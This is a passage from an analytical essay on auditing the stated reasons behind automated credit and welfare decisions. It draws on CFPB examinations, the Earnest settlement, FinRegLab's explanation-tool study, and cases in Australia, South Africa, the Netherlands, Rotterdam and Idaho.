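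As Stewart stresses, this does not prove that access causes plaintiffs to win. Lawyers tend to decline cases they can't prove, and a strong case may lead to both access and victory. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is itself a sign of a strong case. One researcher did all the coding, and there were very few cases without access.

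Stewart proposes letting affected people test the system themselves by submitting up to 50 altered versions of their own record. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, she scores 0.71. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* also proposes allowing a limited number of queries. Such a tool should help most with the error that FCA participants found hardest. If the applicant with the £280,000 income varied that figure and the result stayed the same, they would have evidence that the algorithm had ignored it. An experiment like the FCA's could test whether ordinary people would think of trying this.

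### Adding planted errors to an audit

Auditors can use the FCA's method without its invented algorithm. They take the operator's real notice and build cases from realistic records, planting an error in some of them. They then randomly assign people similar to the operator's applicants to see either the current notice or a comparison notice. A notice that gives both the reasons and the full list of data would be a good comparison, because the FCA did not test that combination. Participants should explain any challenge in their own words, since a real letter doesn't include a list of possible errors to choose from.

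The planted errors should match the ways in which the operator's decisions and notices actually go wrong:

| Planted error | What the participant would have to notice |
|---|---|
| Another person's late payments in the file | The notice contradicts the profile |
| A relevant fact left out of the decision | The outcome looks unreasonable given the profile |
| A false reason that contradicts the record | The notice blames a missed payment that never happened |
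| A false reason that fits the record | Nothing visible: the notice blames a short history, but card use decided |

Participants can't be expected to catch the last kind, and the auditor has to find it by rescoring altered records. Including it still helps, because frequent challenges to it would suggest that participants are guessing.

The auditor should publish the detection rate for each type of error, and can then weight the rates by how common each type is in the operator's own wrong decisions:

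$$\bar d=\sum_t w_t\,d_t$$

Here *d* is the share of participants who detect errors of type *t*, and *w* is that type's share of the operator's errors, which the auditor can estimate from a sample of reviewed cases. The weights can change which explanation helps people catch more errors. At the FCA's detection rates, if 90% of errors were wrong data and the other two types made up 5% each, people would catch 90% of errors with the factor list and 89% with the data list. If half were wrong data and the other two types made up 25% each, people would catch 75% with the factor list and 78% with the data list.

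The auditor should also report how many people challenge correct decisions. In the FCA experiment, about 6% of the data-list group did not accept the correct refusal. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refusals by a lender are wrong, and 6% of the people it correctly refuses challenge the decision. Even if people caught 15 of the 20 errors, the lender would also receive about 59 unfounded challenges. The results should include how many people missed an error but felt confident that they could challenge one, because a reassuring notice harms these people most.

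Such a test can be smaller than the FCA's, which had about 2,215 people per notice so that it could detect differences of 5 points. An auditor needs about 390 people per notice, each seeing one case of the type in question, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

Operators should not plant errors in real decisions, but they can randomly send real applicants one of two lawful notices and count the appeals. Much of the research on credit and benefits does not go as far as testing real applicants. *Trust in Transparency* (2025) had people try a simulated loan system and studied their perceptions, and *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used invented welfare systems to study why people feel they lose control. A trial with real appeals is feasible, however. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Letters to denied disability applicants about employment support programs*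 (2019) describes one in which the US Social Security Administration wrote to about 44,000 refused applicants and compared their appeals with those of 44,000 others. The letters described job services, not the reasons for refusal. They had no detectable effect on appeals at the first two stages, but raised appeals by about 2 percentage points among people refused at a later hearing.

Auditors should count corrected decisions per 1,000 refusals, not the share of appeals that succeed. Healthcare Dive reports that patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance, win more than 80% of their appeals against refused coverage, but that few appeal. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and 16 win with one notice, while 60 appeal and 30 win with another. The second notice corrects almost twice as many decisions, even though a smaller share of its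 appeals succeed (50% against 80%). An auditor would need about 1,800 refused applicants per notice to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in corrected decisions.

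## Audits of explanations in lending

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that some American auto lenders had been sending refused applicants reasons chosen by methods the lenders had never shown to be accurate. The publication summarizes what CFPB examiners found when they inspected lenders that used credit scoring models. The CFPB had added data scientists and software engineers to its examination teams to analyze lenders' data and test their models.

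Some of the auto lenders' models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had kept any input that seemed to make the model more accurate, without having to assess how much it contributed. Models built this way tend to spread their weight over many inputs, which makes it harder to say which four mattered most. The examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices were lawful, including when selecting reasons for refusals based on a model's score. The lenders also had not validated that their selection process gave accurate results, and the examiners told them to test and validate it. The lenders revised their policies and sent validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

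The CFPB found that evidence was missing, not that the reasons were false. A lender that never tested its method may still have sent accurate notices. The CFPB gave no error rate and did not report rescoring any applicants to check their notices. It also named no lenders, and it uses the plural even when a finding concerns a single institution, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problem was.

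In examinations of credit card lenders, CFPB teams built alternative versions of the lenders' models using the same type of algorithm. For most of the models, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce racial disparities with similar accuracy. A team with that much access could probably also have tested the lenders' stated reasons by rescoring altered records.

*CFPB highlights fair lending risks in advanced credit scoring models* (2025), an article by lawyers in the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, called the findings the CFPB's clearest directives yet on deriving notices from machine-learning models. But the CFPB did not say which test a lender should use, so a lender could pick one that its method passes. The findings also cite the two circulars that the CFPB withdrew four months later, although the accuracy rule behind them remains in force.

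### Earnest's drop-down menu

The Massachusetts attorney general examined a much simpler part of the process, the menu from which a lender's staff chose reasons. The lender, Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans, agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the investigation. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the allegations and the terms.

According to the allegations, Earnest employees who refused an applicant chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu lacked some educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the applicant's type of degree, the rank of the school and the loan default rate of its students. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to give a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the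 scoring model had to work out why it had refused the applicant.

If an applicant lost most of her points because many students from her college had defaulted, and the menu had no entry for that, she could not learn the reason from her notice. The attorney general also alleged that this factor penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A missing entry could therefore have hidden the kind of discrimination that notices are supposed to expose.

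An auditor can find missing reasons by comparing the list of scored inputs with the list of reasons available for notices. If an input has no matching reason, the notice will be wrong or incomplete whenever that input is a principal reason for the refusal. This check requires no queries to the model. By contrast, if the missing reason applied to 2% of refusals, an auditor would need to read 149 randomly chosen notices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected notice, and would still have to recognize it. However, a complete list of reasons does not show that employees chose the right ones.

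Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and said it was settling to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. The payment also covered allegations that Earnest had discriminated in its scoring and had automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status, so its size is weak evidence of how serious the alleged problems with the notices were. The settlement does not include a count of the wrong notices or any mention of rescoring.

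The terms are more useful to auditors than the allegations. Earnest must have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models and must make it possible to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice. It must record each model's parameters and dates of use, and the thresholds and dates of its automatic refusal rules. For each application, it must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction.

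These records are nearly enough to replay a decision. The list does not explicitly include the settings of the program that selects the reasons, such as the reference applicant, but the duty to make every reason checkable arguably requires Earnest to keep those too. Some older decisions may be impossible to check because until 2018, according to the attorney general, underwriters could override the model and Earnest had no practice of recording why.

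Earnest checks its own compliance and may hire an outside firm, but does not have to. It must send the attorney general a first report, then annual reports for three years. The attorney general can demand raw data on Massachusetts customers but must keep Earnest's confidential information secret, so the public may never learn how many notices fail the check.

State attorneys general continued to pursue lenders in 2026, but over other conduct. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Joins Nationwide Bipartisan Settlement with Subprime Auto Lender* (2026) announced a settlement between 40 attorneys general and Credit Acceptance Corporation, worth $694 million in cash and debt relief if a court approves it. The coalition mainly alleged that the company made car loans it knew were likely to default, so the case concerned people who got loans rather than people who were refused.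 No public American enforcement action of 2026 appears to have tested whether a lender's stated reasons were accurate.

### Nine sets of reasons for the same refusals

The CFPB and Massachusetts examined real lenders but published no tests of the reasons those lenders gave. FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, tested explanation tools rather than any lender's real notices, and announced the first results in April 2022 (FinRegLab, 2022). Seven companies that sell such tools took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI.

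Five of the companies supplied reasons for the 3,000 simulated refusals. The researchers added reasons from four open-source tools, for a total of nine sets. They applied the tools to two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two complex models, a larger neural network and a set of boosted trees. The data came from real Americans' credit records between 2009 and 2017.

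As described earlier, the tools that listed the largest adverse SHAP shares did best on the complex models. FinRegLab also ran a harder version of the rescoring test, which compared the effect of changing each named input with the effect of changing the input most closely correlated with it. It usually moved numerical inputs by one standard deviation in the favorable direction. This test shows whether a tool can distinguish the factor the model used from a similar one that would look equally plausible in a notice. On the complex models, inputs named by the best group of tools always had more effect than the correlated inputs. Inputs named by the LIME tools did so only 56% of the time.

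The researchers also counted how many of the four reasons each pair of tools shared for the same applicant and model. They first counted exact matches, then sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as credit limits or the age of accounts, and counted matches by category.

| Tools compared | Logistic regression: same input | Logistic regression: same category | Complex models: same input | Complex models: same category |
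|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest adverse SHAP shares | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| All nine | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

On the complex models, even the best tools agreed on fewer than two of four inputs, although they all used versions of the same method. FinRegLab concludes that most disagreement between good tools disappears once broader groups and correlations are taken into account. Its figures for grouping alone support this only when the inputs are sorted into four types of loan product, which raises the overlap to 3.1, but a notice that gave "credit cards" as a reason would be too vague to help anyone. With 14 categories, only about a fifth of the disagreement disappears. The argument from correlation is stronger because the inputs on which the good tools differed were closely related, so their explanations may often have described the same financial problem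 in different ways.

In a second task, FinRegLab asked the companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. It told them which inputs could change in that time and by how much they usually changed. On the complex models, the suggested changes often failed unless there were many of them or they were implausibly large.

The evaluation did not cover the notices that applicants receive. The credit bureau that supplied the data required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so nobody could translate the results into the reason codes that applicants see. FinRegLab also kept the companies' results anonymous and changed their code names between parts of the study. Lenders can therefore learn from the study which type of method works better, but not whether the product they bought works well.

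### Commercial ties and later tests

The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the investment firm Flourish Ventures funded the study. People from Capital One, Discover and the credit bureau TransUnion commented on parts of the work, as did Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, the method that did best. I doubt that these ties produced the main result, because the tests follow published rules and LIME did better than SHAP in one of them. The ties are still a good reason for someone without them to repeat the study.

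Vendors of testing tools also have an interest in what the law requires. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) shows that SolasAI and BLDS, the consultancy whose expertise SolasAI builds on, are suing the CFPB alongside two nonprofits over the agency's April 2026 changes to Regulation B. BLDS sells statistical analysis to financial institutions, among others, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Stricter rules can increase demand for such services, while lenders can save money when rules are loosened.

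Vendors also test their own products. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) reports an experiment that the company says validated the accuracy of its explanations. The paper also argues against competitors who promote interpretable models. A lender could start from such a result but should have someone else repeat the experiment on the lender's own model and refusals.

FinRegLab had no known right answer to test the tools against, so it could only compare them with each other and with random or correlated inputs. Two later studies filled some of the gaps. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated borrowers so that the right answer was known, and Pratama and Tseng checked a written explanation against the figures behind it. Neither study used real notices from a lender.

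### What a bank's own validators check

Banks already have staff who test their models, so a bank might reasonably ask why it also needs an outside auditor. In April 2026 three US banking regulators replaced the guidance that had shaped this testing since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for "effective challenge" by objective experts with enough independence to criticize a model and enough standing to get it changed. These validators examine a model's design, compare its predictions with real outcomes and monitor it over time. They often have access to code and data that outside auditors do not.

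A lending model can predict defaults very well even when the refusal notices list the wrong reasons. A bank can compare a predicted default with what the borrower later did, but no later event shows whether "short credit history" was the true reason for a refusal.

The guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences, and its definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. That definition would probably include a program that calculates Shapley shares but exclude a table that converts those shares into reason codes, or a drop-down menu like Earnest's. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely without testing the step where errors enter its notices.

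Internal validators also lack an auditor's independence. The bank chooses them, pays them and decides what happens to their report. If the bank bought its model from a vendor, the validators may not see its code. An independent auditor of notices would choose the cases, check each stated reason against what the system did, and report to someone other than the bank.

The new guidance puts little pressure on banks to do more. It is mainly relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though it can still face action for breaking the law. The regulators also rescinded their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The new guidance does not cover nonbank lenders such as Earnest.

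Internal validation is still useful to an auditor, who can start from the bank's report and rerun some of its tests on other cases. Under the CFPB's approach in 2025, lenders validated their methods and examiners reviewed the reports. This could work well if the examiners chose some of the cases and published the results.

### What a regulator could publish

No public collection appears to match real notices to the records and models behind them. The public credit datasets used in most studies contain information on applicants and outcomes, but not the reasons lenders gave. Lenders have this material but little incentive to release it. Even with names removed, an unusual combination of balances and dates can identify a borrower.

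A regulator could publish counts instead. Suppose it rescores a random sample of one lender's refusals and checks 500 stated reasons. With invented figures, it might publish this:

| Stated reason | Times checked | Did not lower the score | Lowered the score but was not a principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 210 | 2 | 9 |
| Card balances | 160 | 3 | 11 |
| Short credit history | 95 | 6 | 22 |
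| All other reasons | 35 | 4 | 5 |

In this table, 3% of the stated reasons are plainly false. "Short credit history" is the weakest of the three main reasons, because almost a quarter of the notices that give it list a minor factor as a principal reason. The regulator should combine rare reasons in one row, because a small lender might have given "bankruptcy" only once. It should also publish how many principal reasons the notices left out, and describe the test, the reference applicant and how it drew the sample. None of this reveals a borrower's record or the lender's formula. The CFPB could have published such a table in 2025 without naming any lender.

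Researchers could also test explanation methods on real cases without receiving the data. The regulator would keep the records on its own computers, run the researchers' programs there and return only summary results. To test reason codes, the researchers would need to know roughly what each input means. FinRegLab's 14 categories show that these meanings can be conveyed without disclosing the exact variables.

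### Lenders' defense of reason codes

Lenders can reply that reason codes have long been accepted practice and that Regulation B supplies a list of them. According to FinRegLab, lenders use these codes or similarly broad ones to reduce legal uncertainty and to avoid revealing sensitive details of how they assess applicants. Broad codes can also be easier to understand. "Late mortgage payments" probably means more to most people than separate counts of payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. Lenders grouped inputs this way even when they used simple models.

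Greater detail can do harm, as the FCA experiment showed, and published thresholds could help applicants game the system. These are good arguments against longer notices, but they don't apply to audits, which can check whether the short notices are true without changing their wording.

Broad reason codes make an explanation harder to check. In a model with a thousand inputs, a code such as "credit history" could cover hundreds of them, and almost every refused applicant will do badly on a few. The auditor should therefore change all the inputs under a code together and measure their combined effect. Otherwise a lender could defend nearly any code by pointing to one unfavorable input.

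Lenders might also say that stricter checks would push them back to simpler, less accurate models. The loss of accuracy could be substantial. When FinRegLab compared pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the boosted trees ranked the defaulter as riskier in 87% of pairs and the logistic regression did so in 82%, though that regression was not meant to represent the models lenders had been using. But the same study found explanation methods that performed well on complex models, so a lender can keep its complex model if it can show that its own method is one of them.

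## Audits of explanations in benefits and public services

Unlike a borrower, who can try another lender, a person refused a welfare grant usually has nowhere else to apply. Public agencies also face auditors that lenders rarely do: ombudsmen, national audit offices, judges who review whether a decision was lawful, and journalists with freedom-of-information rights.

### Australia: care funding that no assessor could change

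An older Australian who wants publicly funded care answers 622 questions, and software called the Integrated Assessment Tool turns the answers into a funding classification. A separate algorithm sets a priority category for Support at Home, the home-care program that began on 1 November 2025. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* that one applicant in four is assessed by phone and never meets the assessor.

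The aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because assessors first document their advice in the tool (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026). His description of the inputs was correct, but he did not mention that assessors could not change the result. Assessors had also received mixed messages. A May 2025 guide still allowed them to adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), and the software had override buttons. Yet a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before that guide (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*).

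Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care* in October 2026. He concluded that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and that without more transparency it was a "technological black box". He also found that the department had not met two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. The first was to provide review rights, plain-language explanations, and public business rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

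Anderson established only part of the real logic. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before his report. He welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce assessment results. That is the right question for an auditor to ask, because nobody can show that a description is false without being able to run it.

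Weisenberger reports that Kathy Eagar, an aged care researcher, told the Senate inquiry that the algorithm uses only about 20% of the questions, or roughly 124 of 622. An applicant who spends most of the call describing problems covered by the other 500 cannot know that those answers will not affect her funding. Eagar also gave an example of two people with otherwise identical needs whose functional scores differed by one point. One would get about A$41,000 and the other about A$80,000. To contest the result, the person with less money would need to know about the missing point, which she could not learn from a general description of the tool.

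The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. That distinction helps to reconcile the department's figures with the admission, reported by Aged Care Guide, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. According to Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, officials also acknowledged that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

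Anderson did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so the system still has no published error rate. Successful appeals are a poor substitute for one. Weisenberger counts 834 formal challenges since the program began, nearly five times the previous year's rate, and reports that only 13% of completed reviews produced a different result. Aged Care Guide lists 92 decisions affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 challenges withdrawn and 102 without legal standing. By that count, challengers succeeded in 24% of all cases, or 59% of those decided on the merits. The two sources evidently cover different periods or count differently, and anyone who quotes a success rate for this system should say which cases are in the denominator.

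The department noted Anderson's recommendation of a legal power to replace clinically inappropriate results, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee also called for legislation to restore the override in late November. Yesil rightly adds that an override would not fix the scoring.

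### South Africa: bank deposits counted as income

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to South Africans with almost no income. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the social security agency automatically checked their bank accounts and government databases. The system excluded anyone it assessed as having more than R624 a month, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026).

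A common reason for refusal was "alternative income source identified". Suppose an unemployed woman's sister sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check finds the deposit and the system refuses the grant. The stated reason accurately reports what the system did, but the woman has no income. Mark Gaffley writes in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any bank deposit could count as income, including a temporary loan or money received for someone else. His organization, the Global Center on AI Governance, joined the appeal as a friend of the court to warn about automated decisions, so he is not a neutral observer.

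Here a court acted as the auditor. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants began the case in July 2023. They did not need the software's code to show the main defect, because the regulations set out the checks and the definition of income. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the North Gauteng High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorized the bank and database checks.

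Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025) explains that Twala also criticized outdated databases and required the government to let refused applicants present new evidence on appeal. Without that right, a fuller explanation would have helped the woman very little, because even if she had learned which deposit counted against her, she could not have shown that it was her mother's medicine money.

When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case, the challengers cited a 33% database error rate, which they equated with wrongful exclusion, and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If a third of the refused applicants were eligible and a typical group of 1,000 appealed, about 330 should win, but only 10 would. These are one side's figures, and the calculation fails if the error rate covers all applicants rather than only the refused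 ones. Even so, an auditor who saw a 99% rejection rate alongside any substantial error rate would want to know whether the appeal body looked at new facts or consulted the same databases again.

The number of grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. New regulations changed the grant's rules in the same period, so the fall does not measure how many people the checks wrongly excluded.

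An explanation can also omit the budgetary reason for a test. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) quotes Judge Twala, who called it "unconscionable" for the government to accept that more than 18.3 million people lacked sufficient means while budgeting for 10.5 million. If an agency makes its income test strict to stay within a budget, a letter that mentions only income is accurate about the applicant's case but leaves out why the test is there. Rescoring would not reveal that, so an auditor would have to read the budget papers.

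The orders would let people apply in person, raise the income threshold and progressively increase the grant. Twala gave the government leave to appeal, and an appeal ordinarily suspends such orders. The Department of Social Development disagreed with the judgment's implications for running the grant in its reply, *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement*. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned of costs of up to R139 billion a year, while judges asked whether online applications shut out people without phones or digital skills (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The court had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

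### The Netherlands: three of nine algorithms passed

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines government spending and performance and reports to parliament. Despite its name, it does not decide disputes. In May 2022 it published an audit of nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, including tools for policing, benefits and identity documents. Some were simple decision rules and others were more complex.

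What people knew about the systems affecting them varied by agency. The auditors began with a framework from the year before, rather than with letters to individuals. Its requirements came under five headings: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general computer controls such as access rights, and ethics. The auditors obtained documents from the agencies, interviewed staff and checked the evidence for each requirement. For example, an agency that claimed to monitor its algorithm for bias had to show that it did.

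Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police did not check for bias in their Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The agency for identity data used an outside supplier's algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs and could not verify how the algorithm worked. If asked why the software had rejected a photograph, the agency could only have repeated what the supplier told it.

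The auditors did not choose the nine systems at random, so the pass rate of one in three is not a reliable estimate for the whole government. A pass means that an agency had suitable controls, which make accurate explanations more likely, but it does not establish that any particular explanation was accurate.

The Court of Audit followed up in October 2024 with a survey of 70 government organizations, which reported 433 artificial intelligence systems. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems they used. The survey covered far more systems than the first audit but relied on self-reporting, so it could not show whether the nine algorithms in the first audit had improved.

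### Rotterdam: running the city's fraud score

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud or error. Officials called in many of the highest-ranked people for an investigation but did not tell them what had put them near the top of the list.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, used freedom-of-information law to seek details of such systems across Europe. Rotterdam was unusual in releasing its code and the trained model. The reporters also had training data on 12,707 people the city had previously investigated, and they published a reconstruction of the system with WIRED in March 2023.

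The model took 315 inputs and combined the outputs of 500 decision trees. Because the reporters had the model file, they could alter a profile and rescore it. Being a woman, young, a parent or not fluent in Dutch each raised the score. The reporters also built test characters that differed in several ways at once, which can reveal joint effects.

The reconstruction showed that, for some inputs, the city's data processing kept only whether a caseworker had written a comment about the claimant. A favorable comment and an unfavorable one could therefore become the same value, which a list of inputs would not have revealed. A notice reading "your caseworker's assessment raised your score" would have suggested that the caseworker had criticized the claimant, even though these inputs did not record whether the comment was favorable.

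Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after outside reviewers warned about biased results, so the reconstruction came too late to change any score. It did give the public a much more detailed account of how the scores had arisen. It could not show how many innocent people the city had investigated because of their sex or language. That would have required the scores and outcomes of everyone on welfare in those years, but the training data covered only people whom officials had chosen to investigate.

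### Idaho: a secret formula for disability budgets

Idaho's health department used a formula to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities who received care through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. After the department introduced a new version in 2011, many people's budgets fell sharply. Their notices gave the new amount but did not properly explain why it was lower, and the state said the formula was a trade secret.

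The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people. The federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula. It was in a spreadsheet, so the plaintiffs' experts could follow the calculation line by line and examine the data behind it.

Idaho had derived its budget formula from past records but had discarded about two-thirds of them because of errors and missing information, so a budget calculated exactly as the spreadsheet prescribed could still be far from what a person needed. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction over the inadequate notices. In March 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held that the formula itself produced arbitrary results and that its use violated the participants' right to due process. A settlement approved in 2017 committed the state to developing a new method.

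The plaintiffs first won on the explanation, because the notices were defective regardless of the formula. They could challenge the formula only after they had seen it. This order matters for auditors because if Idaho had answered the first complaint by sending each person an accurate, readable account of the spreadsheet, the notices might have become lawful while the budgets stayed arbitrary.

### What each auditor could obtain

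| Auditor | Evidence in these cases | Main limit | What the auditor can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman (Australia) | The department's account of its system, its trials and its legal powers | No test of whether results were correct | Recommendations |
| Courts (South Africa, Idaho) | Evidence from both sides and, in Idaho, a formula disclosed by order | Someone must sue | Binding orders, subject to appeal |
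| Public audit office (Netherlands) | Documents and staff at several agencies | Checks of controls, not of individual explanations | Public findings to parliament |
| Journalists (Rotterdam) | A model file that the city released | No power to compel disclosure | Publicity |

The journalists had the weakest legal powers but ran the most direct test of a model. Anderson's office could require the department to answer his questions, but he ran no such test because his inquiry had a different purpose. An ombudsman decides whether an agency acted reasonably, and Anderson could decide that from the lack of an override and of a public explanation. To calculate an error rate, he would have had to rescore thousands of assessments, which would have taken much more work and wasn't necessary for his finding.

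Courts can force an agency to hand over what it wants to keep secret, but they hear only the cases that people bring, and they work slowly. More than four years passed between the filing of the Idaho case and the ruling on the formula. The South African applicants were still waiting for a final answer more than three years after they started.

A public audit office can examine a system before anyone complains. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* lists the Australian assessments as a potential audit. Such an audit could supply what Anderson's report lacks if the auditors obtained the version of the algorithm in use on each date, reran a random sample of assessments and had clinicians judge the results. An audit that only checked whether the department had documented its algorithm would mostly repeat the Dutch exercise.

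Agencies can also limit an audit without refusing it. At a parliamentary hearing soon after Anderson's report, the Australian officials could not answer basic questions about how the tool worked and promised answers later. Even an auditor with a right to information needs either someone in the agency who understands the system or access to the system itself.

### Wrong explanations and unfair rules

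An explanation fails if it misdescribes the rule or omits part of it, but even a rule that everyone fully understands fails if it treats people wrongly. The South African refusal was mostly a failure of the rule. Idaho had both failures, because people could not see the formula and the formula was arbitrary. In Australia, Anderson established a failure to explain but left open how often the rule was wrong.

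An auditor can measure the two failures separately on the same cases. To test the explanation, someone applies the published rule to each person's answers and checks whether it gives the recorded result. To test the rule, clinicians assess the same people without seeing that result. Suppose an auditor did this for 400 Australian assessments and found the following, with invented figures:

| | Clinicians agree with the result | Clinicians disagree |
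|---|---|---|
| Published rule gives the recorded result | 312 | 76 |
| Published rule gives a different result | 8 | 4 |

The explanation is right in 388 cases, or 97%. The clinicians reject 80 results, or 20%, and the department could explain 76 of those exactly. If the department published only the 97% figure, its system would look excellent. The 20% figure needs a benchmark, because clinicians also disagree with each other. If two panels working separately differed on 10% of cases, a 20% disagreement with the algorithm would be much less alarming than it first appears.

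There is reason to expect some disagreement, because the Australian tool combines 11 validated assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and Aged Care Insite points out that those errors compound. If each instrument had a 5% chance of a wrong rating, independently of the others, 43% of people would have at least one wrong rating. Many of those errors would not change a person's funding level, but a single error could if the person were near a boundary like the one in Eagar's example.

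Software can also depart from the law it is meant to apply. In August 2025 the same Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. The report's subtitle, as given in the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*, refers to a case in which "the law is changed but the system isn't". In such a case, an agency that copied its explanation from the current legislation would have described a rule its software did not follow. Comparing the explanation with the legislation would not have revealed this, so the auditor has to compare both with the software.

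The remedy depends on which failure the auditor finds. If a system counted someone's loan as income, letting staff override the result might help her, but a better letter would not. An override also adds a step that the agency must explain. Once Australian assessors can replace a result, the published algorithm will no longer reproduce every decision, and the department will need to record who changed the result and why. Otherwise an auditor could not tell a justified correction from a software fault.

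### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

Agencies that look for fraud often refuse to publish their criteria because people could adapt to them. The Dutch state made this argument in a lawsuit over SyRI, a system that linked government records to flag possible welfare fraud. The state kept SyRI's risk model and indicators secret. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked.

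As with private companies, the argument for secrecy is strongest for criteria that a person can easily change or misreport, such as the time of day a claimant submits a form. It is much weaker for most of the inputs the Rotterdam reporters found. A woman cannot lower her score by becoming a man, and a claimant who learns Dutch is not committing fraud. Keeping those inputs secret did more to shield the city from criticism than to protect public money.

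With care and disability budgets, a different concern is that applicants might exaggerate their needs. If one point can be worth A$39,000 a year, an applicant who knew which 124 questions count would have a strong reason to do so. An agency could reasonably withhold the exact boundaries between levels until after the assessment, then tell each person which answers determined their level. A full ban on disclosure would leave honest applicants unable to correct a wrong answer, and the department has already accepted some disclosure by publishing information about the algorithm.

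Agencies can also limit evasion by delaying publication. Rotterdam released a model that it no longer used, so nobody could evade it. Publishing each version some time after retiring it makes evasion only slightly easier, but people refused under that version may by then have missed the deadline to appeal.

### Checking public registers of algorithms

Several governments keep public registers in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. An entry typically covers a system's purpose, the data it uses and the role humans play. The Netherlands launched a national register in December 2022, and Britain requires central government departments to publish records under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

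The best-known checks of public registers have counted their entries. In its 2024 survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the 433 reported systems, or about 22, were in the Dutch register. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee of the British House of Commons reported that the British register had held just 33 records that January. Both checks concern systems missing from a register and do not establish whether the existing entries are true.

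No published check from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a sample of register entries with the running systems. Anderson's remark about the Australian algorithm comes closest. He considered whether outsiders could reproduce results from the published information, but left the question open.

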